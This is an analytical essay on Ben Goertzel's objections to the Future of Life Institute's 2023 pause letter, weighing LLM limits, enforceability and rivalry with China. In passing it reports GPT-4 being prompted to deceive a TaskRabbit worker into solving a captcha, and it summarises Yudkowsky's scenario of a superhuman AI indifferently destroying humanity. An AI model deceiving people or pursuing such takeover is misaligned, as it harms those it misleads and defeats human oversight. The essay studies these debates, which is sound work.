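# Ben Goertzel's case against the 2023 letter calling for a six-month AI pause

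## What the pause letter asked for, and who Ben Goertzel is

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all artificial intelligence laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute (FLI) is a think tank that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The letter is dated 22 March 2023 and made headlines around the world a week later. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. Ben Goertzel, a US-Brazilian researcher who has spent most of his career trying to build machines with general intelligence, did not sign it. He thought the systems in question were too limited to justify a pause, expected a pause to fail, and wanted people outside the large companies to build more advanced AI first, openly and without a central owner.

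GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, is a large language model (LLM), an AI system that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. A training run is the computation that produces such a model. It works through the text piece by piece, adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. A bigger run uses more text, adjusts more numbers, or both. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) needed a way to tell which systems would count as "more powerful than GPT-4". Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, offer the total computation in a training run as a good proxy, so that a pause could cover every run above some threshold. Neither the letter nor the FAQs give a figure for the threshold.

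FLI and Goertzel define artificial general intelligence (AGI) slightly differently. FLI uses the term for systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". In *Don’t Shut Down AI Development*, Goertzel (2023) uses it for systems that can generalize creatively beyond their experience, as humans do. A model trained on enough text might do well at almost any familiar task and still not meet Goertzel's definition, which explains some of the disagreement over whether language models lead to AGI.

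### The case for a pause

"Pause Giant AI Experiments", FLI's open letter, argued that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build and deploy systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether people should let machines fill their information channels with propaganda, whether they should automate every job, including the fulfilling ones, and whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace them. It also asked whether they should risk losing control of civilization. It argued that "unelected tech leaders" should not make these decisions.

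These dangers are quite different. Propaganda and lost jobs come from how people use a tool, and GPT-4 could already contribute to both, while replacement by nonhuman minds would require systems that nobody had built in 2023. The letter's reading list is similarly mixed. It includes both a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the harms of large language models and *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on machines that far exceed human intelligence. People supported the pause for different reasons, and they didn't have to agree on one.

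FLI's central argument was that developers should build powerful AI only once there is well-justified confidence that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, with more confidence required for larger possible effects. FLI also quoted OpenAI, which had written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit how fast they increased their computing power. FLI replied that the point had come.

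The letter called on laboratories to pause only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium.

During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for the design of advanced AI, and outside experts would audit compliance. The Future of Life Institute set a high bar for those protocols: a system that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers would turn to making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust. Meanwhile developers would work with policymakers on a longer list:

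- regulators dedicated to AI, with auditing and certification
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and similar methods for telling real content from synthetic and for tracing leaked models
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

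Most of this is a program for building institutions, and the six months were meant to get it started.

The Future of Life Institute wrote that it wanted only a step back from the race to ever-larger models whose abilities nobody could foresee, not a pause on AI development in general. In its answers to questions, it repeated that laboratories could continue other research and that products already on the market could stay there. It said it was addressing a very small pool of actors. It cited human cloning, changes to the human germline and the 1975 Asilomar conference as precedents for restraint. At Asilomar, scientists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming the work.

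### Who signed, and what followed

FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several organizations concerned with AI. The other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. Bengio, a Turing Prize winner at the University of Montreal, and Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, head the list. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the writer Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and John Hopfield, who invented an early type of neural network, also signed. Three research scientists at DeepMind, one of the laboratories developing advanced AI, signed too.

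Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, is a more surprising signatory. He doubts that language models can discover scientific principles, and Goertzel quotes him on that point in arguing against the pause. People with low expectations of the technology evidently took both sides.

By 31 March, FLI counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signatories, and by 5 May it counted 27,565 signatures in all. The earliest lists included false names, which people added after someone shared the embargoed text on social media before FLI was ready to publish. FLI then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list.

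In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, a post on his own site, Bengio explained why he signed the letter. Progress had accelerated unexpectedly, he wrote, and a year earlier he would probably not have signed. Machines could now pass for human in conversation, and he feared that people would exploit this for political ends. Competition between companies had also intensified since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, and he saw a real risk that they would rush and abandon the transparency and open science of the previous decade. He called the idea that GPT-4 would become autonomous technically wrong, and thought the likely danger was harm done by malicious or careless people using such tools and their successors. His view of GPT-4 was not far from Goertzel's, but he drew a different conclusion from the uncertainty about what would come next.

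He had only slim hope that the companies would slow down. A year after the letter, FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that more than 30,000 people had signed it but the AI companies had not paused. "If anything they have sped up," he wrote. He could point to movement on regulation, including the European Union's AI Act, but companies kept training larger models. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher whose work FLI had cited in the letter, was still calling for a pause on training the most advanced models in November 2026.

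### Goertzel's work

Goertzel earned his degrees in mathematics because the AI research of his student years, mostly rule-based expert systems, bored him. He tells the story in a 2026 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, which Shapira published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. When the web arrived, he became convinced that AI should run as the internet does, on machines all over the world with no central owner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later the best-known writer on the danger of extinction from AI, visited Goertzel's first AI company, Webmind, and gave a talk about why the staff should stop their work.

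Goertzel writes that he introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2004–5, and he dates his book of that title to 2005. It is safer to say that he popularized the term, as Al-Sibai does in *Job Degrader*, on the news site Futurism, and as the author's note to Goertzel's 2023 essay does. He has organized research conferences on AGI since 2006, when few people in the field would use the phrase.

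Goertzel's main technical project is OpenCog, whose current version is called Hyperon. It combines neural networks with logical reasoning and with programs that evolve by a kind of natural selection, all of them reading and rewriting one shared graph of knowledge. He thinks an LLM can be a component of such a system but cannot become an AGI by itself. In 2017 he founded SingularityNET, which he still leads, to run AI across many parties' computers with no single controller.

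He was therefore a competitor of the companies that FLI wanted to pause, though a much smaller one. In 2026 Shapira asked him whether he would speed up or slow down AI research if the change applied equally to everyone. Goertzel said he would speed it up, because he expected to reach AGI before the others anyway. That is a reason to read his arguments with some care. He had raised a similar suspicion about the letter's signatories in 2023, writing that some might want to slow their rivals while their own projects caught up, though he believed that most were sincerely worried.

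His disagreement with the people most afraid of AGI is much older than the pause letter. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and with which Yudkowsky is closely associated, had sponsored some of his early work. In 2010 he attacked its outlook in a blog post, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". In 2023 he summed up Yudkowsky's view as the belief that AGI will almost certainly destroy humanity unless its makers follow a highly refined theory of ethics that nobody yet has. Shapira read him a passage from the 2010 post in which Goertzel describes the belief that anyone who goes ahead with AGI without complete certainty of its safety is "committing the Holocaust", and answers that holding back beneficial AGI over speculative worries is closer to "killing my grandma", since advanced AGI could surely help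 cure disease.

The old opponents did not all back the letter either. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, signed it, but Yudkowsky argued that a six-month pause was nowhere near enough.

### What he said, and when

Goertzel answered FLI almost at once, in a comment to the online magazine Mindplex on 30 March 2023. Angelica (2023), in *Should we pause development of AI systems smarter than GPT-4*, quotes him arguing that six months without bigger models would not move company bosses to support a basic income for the poorest countries, and that halting a technology, like suspending free speech, needs a strong justification. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, also refused to sign. Goertzel's essay of 26 April, also in Mindplex, repeats both points nearly word for word and adds the rest of his 2023 case, on the limits of language models, competition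 with China and decentralized AGI.

In the first week of May, Goertzel spoke to the news agency AFP at the Web Summit in Rio de Janeiro. The Star's *Expert* (2023) carried the interview on 9 May. He told AFP that current systems were not dangerous superhuman AI, and that the spread of misinformation was no more a reason to stop them than it was to ban the internet.

Goertzel is clearly connected to the outlet Mindplex, but SingularityNET's ownership of it remains unconfirmed. He has long used the word "mindplex" for something between a single mind and a society (Yudkowsky coined it at his request), and in the April essay he gives Mindplex as an example of a system in which humans and AI can improve each other. He leaves it out of the essay's list of SingularityNET projects, though that list ends in "and so forth".

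Goertzel was a guest on FLI's own podcast in about mid-2025, in an episode called *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)*. He made his fuller arguments in 2026, mostly in reply to other people. He debated Shapira around May; Shapira links to his "hard question to Goertzel" in the notes to a livestream of 22 May. On 14 September, Goertzel (2026) published *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, a reply to Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who had just urged the leading laboratories to slow the improvement of their models. Altman, who had refused in 2023, quickly co-signed Amodei's call, according to Goertzel. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel challenges Anthropic's wish to preserve an option to slow or temporarily pause development in case AI systems that build their own successors get out of control.

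Goertzel's 2026 posts are poor evidence of what he thought about the letter when it appeared, because by then the subject was no longer GPT-4. He had also come to accept that much of what the new advocates of slowing down said was reasonable, though he still saw self-interest and elitism mixed in.

Goertzel and the pause supporters part on three points:

- Goertzel held that larger language models posed no emergency, while FLI wanted no more powerful system until there was good reason to think it safe.
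- He expected a pause to hold back only those who obeyed it and to solve none of the underlying social problems; FLI thought a handful of developers could stop together and use the time to agree on safeguards.
- Where FLI looked to regulators and outside auditors to keep powerful AI in check, Goertzel wanted AGI to develop on open networks that no company or government controls.

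## Were models beyond GPT-4 dangerous enough to pause?

Goertzel expected GPT-5 and GPT-6 to be better versions of GPT-4 with the same basic limits. He wrote in April 2023 that large language models "utterly lack the sort of cognitive architecture" that human-level intelligence needs, and that training a bigger one therefore could not produce an AGI by surprise. He said the vast majority of AI researchers knew this, though he cited no survey.

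### Goertzel's argument in 2023

Older AI programs did narrow tasks, such as playing chess or driving cars. Goertzel argued that LLMs look general because their training text covers almost everything people do. In his description, a model handles a request by drawing on its memory of similar requests and blending the responses that people have described. This description is loose, since a trained model holds adjusted numbers, not an archive it can search. The web is so big that most requests resemble something on it, but he argued that the method fails when a request doesn't. He said LLMs were weak at real invention, highly novel situations, and long chains of careful original reasoning.

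A system would need those abilities, and some capacity to act on its own, before it could threaten anyone by itself. Goertzel thought that an LLM without them was about as dangerous as Reddit or TikTok, which also help malicious people, confuse naive ones and do some good. He blamed the harm from made-up answers on users who forget they are using early-stage software, and the harm from lost jobs on societies that fail to provide work or welfare.

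He then applied the proactionary principle, the philosopher Max More's rule for judging proposed restrictions on technology. Under this principle, people should assess risks by the available science instead of popular perception, consider both a restriction's drawbacks and the opportunities it forgoes, and favor measures proportionate to the probability and size of the harm. Goertzel concluded that a pause needs a danger as clear as a mutated killer virus. He would accept a ban on an LLM that demonstrably turned its users into murderous psychopaths, or on a 3D printer designed to make bombs from kitchen ingredients. He would not ban general-purpose 3D printers, although some can print guns. He thought the dangers listed in the letter fell short of this standard, calling them "weak tea".

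Goertzel's reading is stricter than More's wording. More's wording makes measures proportionate to both the probability and magnitude of harm, so a small chance of an enormous harm can justify some restraint, whereas Goertzel asked for an "immediate huge deadly threat". Developers find out what a model can do mostly after they have trained it, so a rule that allows restraint only when danger is clear will nearly always permit the training run. FLI's rule, which requires well-justified confidence in advance, would tend to block the run, because nobody can show much about the safety of a model that doesn't exist yet.

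The greatest harm Goertzel counted against a pause was death. About 130,000 people die every day from diseases related to aging, he wrote, and even a slightly superhuman AGI could greatly reduce that number. Over six months, that is roughly 24 million people. But it is hard to blame the pause for those deaths if his other claims are right. He held that LLM training is not the path to AGI, that pausing it wouldn't necessarily delay AGI, and that a pause might even speed AGI up if the engineers moved to better designs, though he doubted they would. The deaths count against the letter only to the extent that GPT-5 would have made a better component of an AGI than GPT-4, which he thought possible. The more certain harm was a delay in the ordinary uses of better models, in medicine and nearly every industry.

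Goertzel misidentifies the AI system in one of his examples. He describes chemists who used ChatGPT to look for new medicines, then reversed the search and got 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. The 2022 study used a model built to generate therapeutic drugs, not ChatGPT, as the Future of Life Institute correctly says in its FAQs. Goertzel answered that terrorists lack materials, not ideas, and that any company hired to make the molecules would recognize them as variations on a known agent and refuse. That may well be right whichever program found them. But he also used the variations to illustrate how LLMs stay close to their training data, and the study can't support that point because its model wasn't an LLM. If anything, the example weakens his case, because a specialized program with no general intelligence had produced dangerous knowledge.

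### People who doubted LLMs and still wanted a pause

In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) answers people who think AGI is hype. It says that AI systems keep getting more powerful and "we don't know their upper bound", and cites OpenAI's own report that testers could prompt GPT-4 into tricking a worker on the site TaskRabbit into solving a captcha, the puzzle websites use to keep bots out. The answer predates Goertzel's essay and does not mention him, and he isn't quite its target, since he expected human-level AGI by about 2029. It does expose a weakness in his essay, where he admits that the precise capabilities and limitations of LLMs "are not yet solidly known" but later calls it "almost certain" that the next two generations will share the most important limitation.

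Gary Marcus is harder for Goertzel to answer because the two agreed about the technology. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, posted just before the letter came out, Marcus called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI and said he was worried about "Mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems that are widely deployed and connected to everything. He argued that a person of modest intelligence with the nuclear codes could destroy the world, so "the critical variable is not intelligence but power". He noted that a company called Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate other software, and that Europol, the European police agency, was warning about fraud, impersonation and terrorism. After the letter came out, he replied to its critics in general in *The Open Letter Controversy*, saying that LLMs were not close to AGI but could still "rip apart our social fabric".

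This means that models could be an emergency without being AGI, but it doesn't lead directly to the letter's remedy. The systems Marcus feared were already on sale, and the letter would have stopped the training of new ones while leaving those on the market. Marcus later wrote that he would have preferred his own proposal, a temporary ban on wide deployment but not on research, until regulators had something like the approval process for medicines. He thought the letter "too hypey" about AGI and saw no realistic chance of a moratorium, but he signed because he wanted people to speak up together. In June 2023 he declined to sign a shorter statement about extinction, telling AFP in an interview that the scenarios were not concrete enough (Hürriyet Daily News, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*). He has kept to this position. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress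 rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he says that nobody can really align LLMs, that is, make them reliably do what people intend.

Goertzel has since moved toward Marcus's view. "I also think subhuman AI could kill everybody," he told Shapira in 2026, giving the example of a buggy or hacked AI coding tool connected to the US military's systems. That is much closer to Marcus's fool with the nuclear codes than to TikTok.

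### Yudkowsky and the random mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted much more than a six-month pause. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson sums up Yudkowsky's article in *Time* as a call to stop scaling up AI entirely. The argument is roughly that very few of the minds that someone could build would care about the particular things that humans value. A superhuman AI without those values would have its own uses for the world's matter, including the atoms in people, and would treat humans much as a builder treats the ants on a plot of land, without needing to hate them. On this view, extinction is the default outcome unless the AI's makers first work out how to give it the right values.

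Goertzel replied that the odds for a randomly chosen mind may be as bad as Yudkowsky says, but that developers don't choose minds at random. They model AI systems partly on human minds and then teach them within human culture. In 2026 he compared this with parenthood, saying that a random child won't love him but that his own children are not random. When Shapira questioned him, Goertzel agreed that an extremely intelligent system with terrible values is probably possible, but he was unsure whether such systems make up a large share of the possibilities. He thought all that matters is whether people will build one.

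The reply works better for the AGI that Goertzel wants to build than for the systems the letter was about. He told Shapira that LLMs are not much like the human brain and learn from the internet, not through life experience. He also said he had tried and failed to convince himself that an AGI that starts out selfish will become compassionate. He has a mathematical argument that an AGI with good values would keep them while rewriting its own code, but it applies to systems well above human level, not ones that have just reached it. So in his view, safety depends a lot on who builds the first AGI and how, and he thinks the big companies are going about it badly.

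Neither man has a good estimate of the risk. In 2023 Goertzel called the scenarios in which humanity dies out without AGI "at least as likely" as those in which AGI kills everyone. Asked for a probability of doom in 2026, he offered π percent and called trying to pin down such odds a fool's game. These positions don't really fit together, since the 2023 claim is itself a comparison of such odds. Aaronson, whom Goertzel quoted as an ally in 2023, was more careful. He could imagine a story in which GPT-5 leads to everyone's death and another in which it saves the world, and he couldn't see why the first was vastly more likely.

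Yudkowsky's argument bears on the pause only if bigger LLMs lead toward AGI. On that, Goertzel had at least proposed a test.

### Jazz, relativity and models with a cutoff date

Goertzel said that an LLM trained only on music up to 1900 would never invent jazz. If asked to combine West African rhythms with classical chord progressions, it might produce a "polyrhythmic Mozart", but not the music of Duke Ellington or John Coltrane. He quoted a similar challenge from Marcus, which was to train an LLM only on text from before some year and show that it can discover a single scientific principle that people discovered afterward. Goertzel strongly suspected that no pure LLM could do it.

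Goertzel conceded that most people would fail the jazz test too, but he answered that some humans do invent genres and that every small child routinely goes well beyond its experience. The test is hard to score because he never said how far from Mozart the music would have to be. Marcus's version is easier to score, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers began to build the models for it. Bilder (2025), in *AI Like It's 1930*, proposed a model limited to text from before 1930, to see whether researchers could use it to recreate later scientific breakthroughs or new movements in art and music. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a 1911 cutoff to see whether a model could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

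The early results favor Goertzel. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on reporting in *Nature*, describes a model called Machina Mirabilis. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained it on text from before 1900 and gave it physical puzzles that led to quantum theory and relativity. One answer about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But most of its answers failed, imitating the language of old physics without showing an understanding of how the phenomena fit together.

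A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on English text published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether it could learn to program even though its training text predates digital computers. They showed it a few short Python programs and gave it 100 tries at each new problem. It solved some, but every correct answer was a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting letters, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and his colleagues think this suggests a grasp of inverse functions, and they found that models trained on old text improve slowly but steadily with size.

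Later knowledge leaks into these experiments. For example, talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws because the filters missed some later text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with 2,344 historical events and finds that history-limited models get worse at predicting event descriptions from around their cutoff dates onward, so the filtering seems to work at least in part. The paper also warns that a right answer about an event before the cutoff may come from a leaked modern account.

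Size is the worse problem. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be weaker than GPT-4, and the letter was about systems stronger than GPT-4. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes talkie as one of the largest models of its kind as of September 2026, and reports that telling a modern model to act as if it knew nothing after some date does not reliably work. A small model's failure to discover relativity is weak evidence about GPT-6.

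### Evidence from newer systems

Researchers can also run the test on a modern model by giving it an unsolved problem, which works as a cutoff because no training text contains the answer. One such result already counts against Goertzel's forecast that the inability to take "sizable creative leaps" would persist.

In May 2026 an AI refuted a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. 张 quotes Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, who called it a genuine conceptual advance because the system introduced small new abstractions rather than only searching by brute force. He added that it also combined ideas already in the literature and was not an Einstein-like discovery out of nowhere.

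The Erdős result counts against Goertzel's doubts about original reasoning. Whether it also refutes his claim about leaps depends on what counts as a leap. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defends a narrower version of that claim in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He distinguishes abduction, which proposes a new explanation when data are scarce, from deduction, which derives what follows from given premises, and induction, which generalizes from many cases. He grants that a modern LLM could plausibly do the deductive part of general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, but denies that it could come up with those assumptions. The Erdős result does not refute Zahavy's claim, because Erdős had supplied the conjecture and refuting it took no new theory of the physical world. But Zahavy's claim is much smaller than Goertzel's of 2023, and smaller than Marcus's challenge, in which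 he asked for one principle.

Mullainathan's own research gives Goertzel some support. 张 reports that in July 2026 Mullainathan and his colleagues gave an AI model of orbital mechanics several simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would work out the law of gravitation. It learned something, but it produced a different law of gravity for each system, each with its own errors. Since the model was not a general-purpose LLM, its failure is only indirect evidence about GPT-5 or GPT-6. Mullainathan thinks an AI scientist would have to understand existing human knowledge, real-world data and how to handle mathematical objects all at once, which is similar to Goertzel's view that an LLM needs other parts around it.

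Goertzel has changed his mind more about danger than about creativity. He told Shapira that the cybersecurity risks now appearing with LLMs, such as the model Mythos, strengthen the case for replacing the world's software with formally verifiable code, which comes with a mathematical proof that it does what it should. He also worried about the weapons scientists might invent by 2040 with the help of a later ChatGPT that was still short of AGI. In 2023 he had dismissed the concern about chemical weapons because he thought terrorists did not lack ideas.

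GPT-4 was not an emergency, and Goertzel's judgment of it looks sound, but the letter was about the models that would come next. FLI's modest point that the upper bound was unknown has held up better than his near-certainty. By his own proactionary standard, LLMs that might help people attack computer systems or invent weapons are also better candidates for restraint than the ones he compared to TikTok.

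### Does the newer technology rescue the claim?

Goertzel said in 2026 that the companies no longer sell bare LLMs. For mathematics and programming, he told Shapira, developers put the LLM in a loop with another program, such as a code interpreter or a formal verifier that checks each step of a proof. This gives the system the contact with reality that the LLM lacks. Separate memory stores let a system carry information from one session to the next. He still says that LLMs recombine what developers fed into them "in a shallow way", and that nobody in the industry is trying to make them more creative because creativity isn't needed to make money.

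He puts more weight on continual learning. Developers train a model, freeze its internal numbers and put it to use. The model can work with the text in front of it, but it learns nothing lasting from doing so. If developers keep training it on new material, it tends to lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A brain learns while it acts. Goertzel doubts that anyone will reach AGI with frozen models and add-on memories, and the Erdős result doesn't refute him. An LLM by itself may never become an AGI in his sense.

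That saves the claim about AGI but not the argument against the pause. In 2023 Goertzel allowed one exception to his reassurance about GPT-5 and GPT-6: OpenAI might start building "radically different sorts of cognitive architectures" and sell them under the GPT name. If verifiers and memory stores count as radically different, the exception applies and his reassurance no longer holds. If they don't, and he says that adding them "doesn't go far enough", then fairly ordinary descendants of GPT-4 already pose risks he takes seriously. The letter would have covered these systems in either case, because its limit depended on how powerful a system is, whatever its design.

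## Could a pause be enforced, and would six months have helped?

In April 2023, Goertzel gave two reasons to think a pause would be pointless even if GPT-4's successors might be dangerous. He argued that six months without bigger models would leave the real problems unchanged, and that those who stopped would fall behind those who carried on. In 2026 he added that no government could enforce a pause if AGI can run on ordinary computers scattered around the world. These three arguments have different weak points.

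### Would six months have changed anything?

Goertzel expected AI to take jobs everywhere, and he expected poor countries to be the last to get a universal basic income, a regular payment to every person. He thought no pause, however long, would change that. More generally, he thought societies adapt to a technology only while it is changing them. He wrote that "it's not viable or realistic to pause AI development", rearrange the economy and then start again, because people will learn which arrangements they need as the effects appear.

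He also thought a six-month pause would not make "a shit of difference" to who profits. In his account, most innovation starts out free or publicly funded, and big technology companies then capture it for their shareholders. Unless values changed, he expected the threats to be the same "six months or ten years from now".

Goertzel is probably right about basic income, but the Future of Life Institute never offered the pause as a way to get it. The institute wanted developers to spend the six months on safety protocols and audits while regulation got started. In its FAQs, it admitted that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but said a pause could help "channel the political will" for that work.

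FLI cites the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as an example of a field pausing to think, and credits the rules agreed there with huge progress in biotechnology afterwards. That's a fair answer to Goertzel's claim that nobody can pause "one leg of progress" while the others continue. It's a weaker answer to his point about learning from use. The biologists mainly feared that something would escape from a laboratory, which they could guard against before they had any products to sell, whereas job losses appear only after a technology is on the market.

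Dario Amodei, who now wants to slow AI down, makes a better argument than Goertzel did that a pause in 2023 would have been futile. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause "made little sense" then because nobody could have said what to do with the time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious extent, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models a "gold mine" for such research and thinks an extra year or two of it could greatly reduce the risk. He ran one of the laboratories that FLI wanted to pause, so he had other reasons to dislike the idea, but his is a serious argument against FLI's hope that researchers would use the six months to make models safer.

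It counts for less against the plan to build institutions. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole field down deliberately. More than three years without a pause had not produced those tools, so starting on them in 2023 would have been worthwhile. But people can design inspections and draft laws while companies keep training models. FLI's case for also stopping the training rested on a guess that a halt would prompt governments to act.

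### What the signatories expected

In the spring of 2023 two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, sent 143 emails asking early signatories of the letter why they had signed. They got 37 responses and interviewed 21 people (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said he had neither expected nor hoped for one and didn't believe any other signatory had. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

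Most of the signatories in the sample wanted attention from the public, regulators or developers. Alan Winfield thought a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. A few wanted much more than FLI did. James Koppel, for example, thought no system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop, and that even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to try. The sample is small and self-selected, but it comes from the early signatories, whose names gave the letter much of its weight.

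Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads FLI, said six months after the letter that he had not expected it to stop the companies. In an April 2023 interview, he had blamed the race on "Moloch", a monster in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Tegmark used the name for competitive pressure that drives people to outcomes none of them chose.

According to this defense of the letter, Goertzel's prediction was right but doesn't matter. He had taken the request literally and asked what would go right or wrong if the big Western companies really paused. If the letter was mainly an alarm, it doesn't matter much that six months would have been too short, and his better argument is that GPT-4 and its successors did not justify an alarm.

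### Who would have fallen behind?

Goertzel wrote that "China could fairly easily overtake the US in big-LLM development" if the US slowed down. He added that China did not hesitate to use its best AI for the military and for espionage. He argued that a pause would make "whoever plays along with the pause fall behind" and lose their role in guiding the technology.

Goertzel quoted Eric S. Raymond, a programmer and open-source advocate, who went further. Raymond thought competition for power would carry the world past any dangerous threshold with or without a moratorium. He said a moratorium would only ensure that "the public has no idea what's going on in the labs" and that control of the most powerful AI went to "the most secretive and paranoid of power-seekers".

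The Future of Life Institute had already answered the point about other countries in its FAQs, which addressed critics in general. It said that the pause would cover only the largest training runs, that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'", and that nobody "wins" by developing AI that might be uncontrollable. The institute also believed that the laboratories would like a pause but kept going because of competitive pressure, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

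FLI and Raymond disagree about what the competitors want. Two laboratories might both most like everyone to stop, and each might keep training only because it fears the other will. In that case, if each can check on the other, both can stop and neither has a reason to restart. But if each would most like to train while the other stands idle, the pause also needs penalties, because a laboratory that sees its rival stop has even more to gain by continuing.

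If FLI was right that nobody wins by building uncontrollable AI, laboratories would only need reassurance that the others would pause too, while the power-seekers Raymond described would need someone able to punish them. The letter allowed for both cases by asking for a verifiable pause by all key actors, and for a government moratorium if they couldn't arrange one. But in 2023 there was no international system for checking on AI laboratories, let alone punishing them. Benjamin Kuipers, another signatory whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, thought a pause was unlikely, partly because the companies didn't trust one another to stop.

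Goertzel's futility argument (six months would change nothing) and his defection argument (a pause could let China overtake the US) can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. Six months is very little time for reforming welfare but quite a lot in a commercial race. He also didn't claim that China would need only six months, since his sentence about China gives no length of time.

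The defection argument fits badly with Goertzel's other views. He held that LLMs were not the path to AGI and that GPT-5 would probably be about as dangerous as a social network. In that case, if China took the lead in LLMs, the US would lose business and some military advantage, but that wouldn't decide who controls AGI. Raymond's warning is frightening only if bigger training runs lead to something dangerous, which FLI believed and Goertzel denied. In 2026 Goertzel also wrote that AI capabilities spread to everyone else "within months" whoever leads. If so, a company that paused could catch up fairly soon.

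FLI has a similar problem, because its answer on China works only if the pause is short, yet it admitted that the governance work would take longer than six months. The letter asked for "at least" six months, and an extension would have given rivals the time to catch up that FLI said they wouldn't have, unless they had joined the pause by then. FLI didn't estimate in its FAQs how far behind the rivals were.

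### Does advanced AI need giant data centers?

In his 2023 essay, Goertzel called attempts to stop progress "futile" and "theatrical", but he did not argue that a pause would be unenforceable. He also wrote that people could now run huge AI systems on networks with "no centralized controller, owner or regulator". He recommended those networks as a better way to build AGI and drew no conclusion from them about policing a pause.

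Goertzel made that argument in 2026, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe*, against Anthropic's proposed option to pause. As he describes the proposal, several well-funded laboratories in several countries would agree to stop under the same conditions, and each could verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic modeled the proposal on arms control, including the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but conceded that such systems had taken decades to build and that "we don't have that long".

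Goertzel called this "a wish with a footnote". He pointed out that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, makes a country richer, so the US would be asking poorer countries to give up economic growth as well as military strength. His main objection was that Anthropic had assumed, without saying so, that the most capable AI comes from large training runs on computers that are easy to find. Inspectors can verify a pause only if that is true. If AGI can run on ordinary machines, there is no giant installation to watch and no clear threshold for a developer to cross.

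Goertzel thinks his own system, Hyperon, could bring this about. Companies train LLMs by backpropagation, which measures the error in a model's final output and passes corrections back through the whole network. When thousands of chips share a model, they have to exchange results constantly, so companies put them close together with very fast connections. Goertzel prefers methods such as predictive coding, in which each part of a network learns mostly from the parts next to it. He says this kind of learning can run on large networks of ordinary computers or on modest server farms, and that the parts of Hyperon that aren't neural networks need special hardware even less.

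That is a plan for a future system. Goertzel writes "if we do manage to pull off" AGI with Hyperon, and he offers no example of a network of ordinary computers matching the leading LLMs. Later in the same post he drops the "if" and says that Anthropic's pause "was never enforceable" in the world Hyperon would create, but that conclusion depends on his forecast being right. He also grants that Anthropic's assumption makes sense for a company so committed to LLMs, and LLMs were what FLI wanted to pause.

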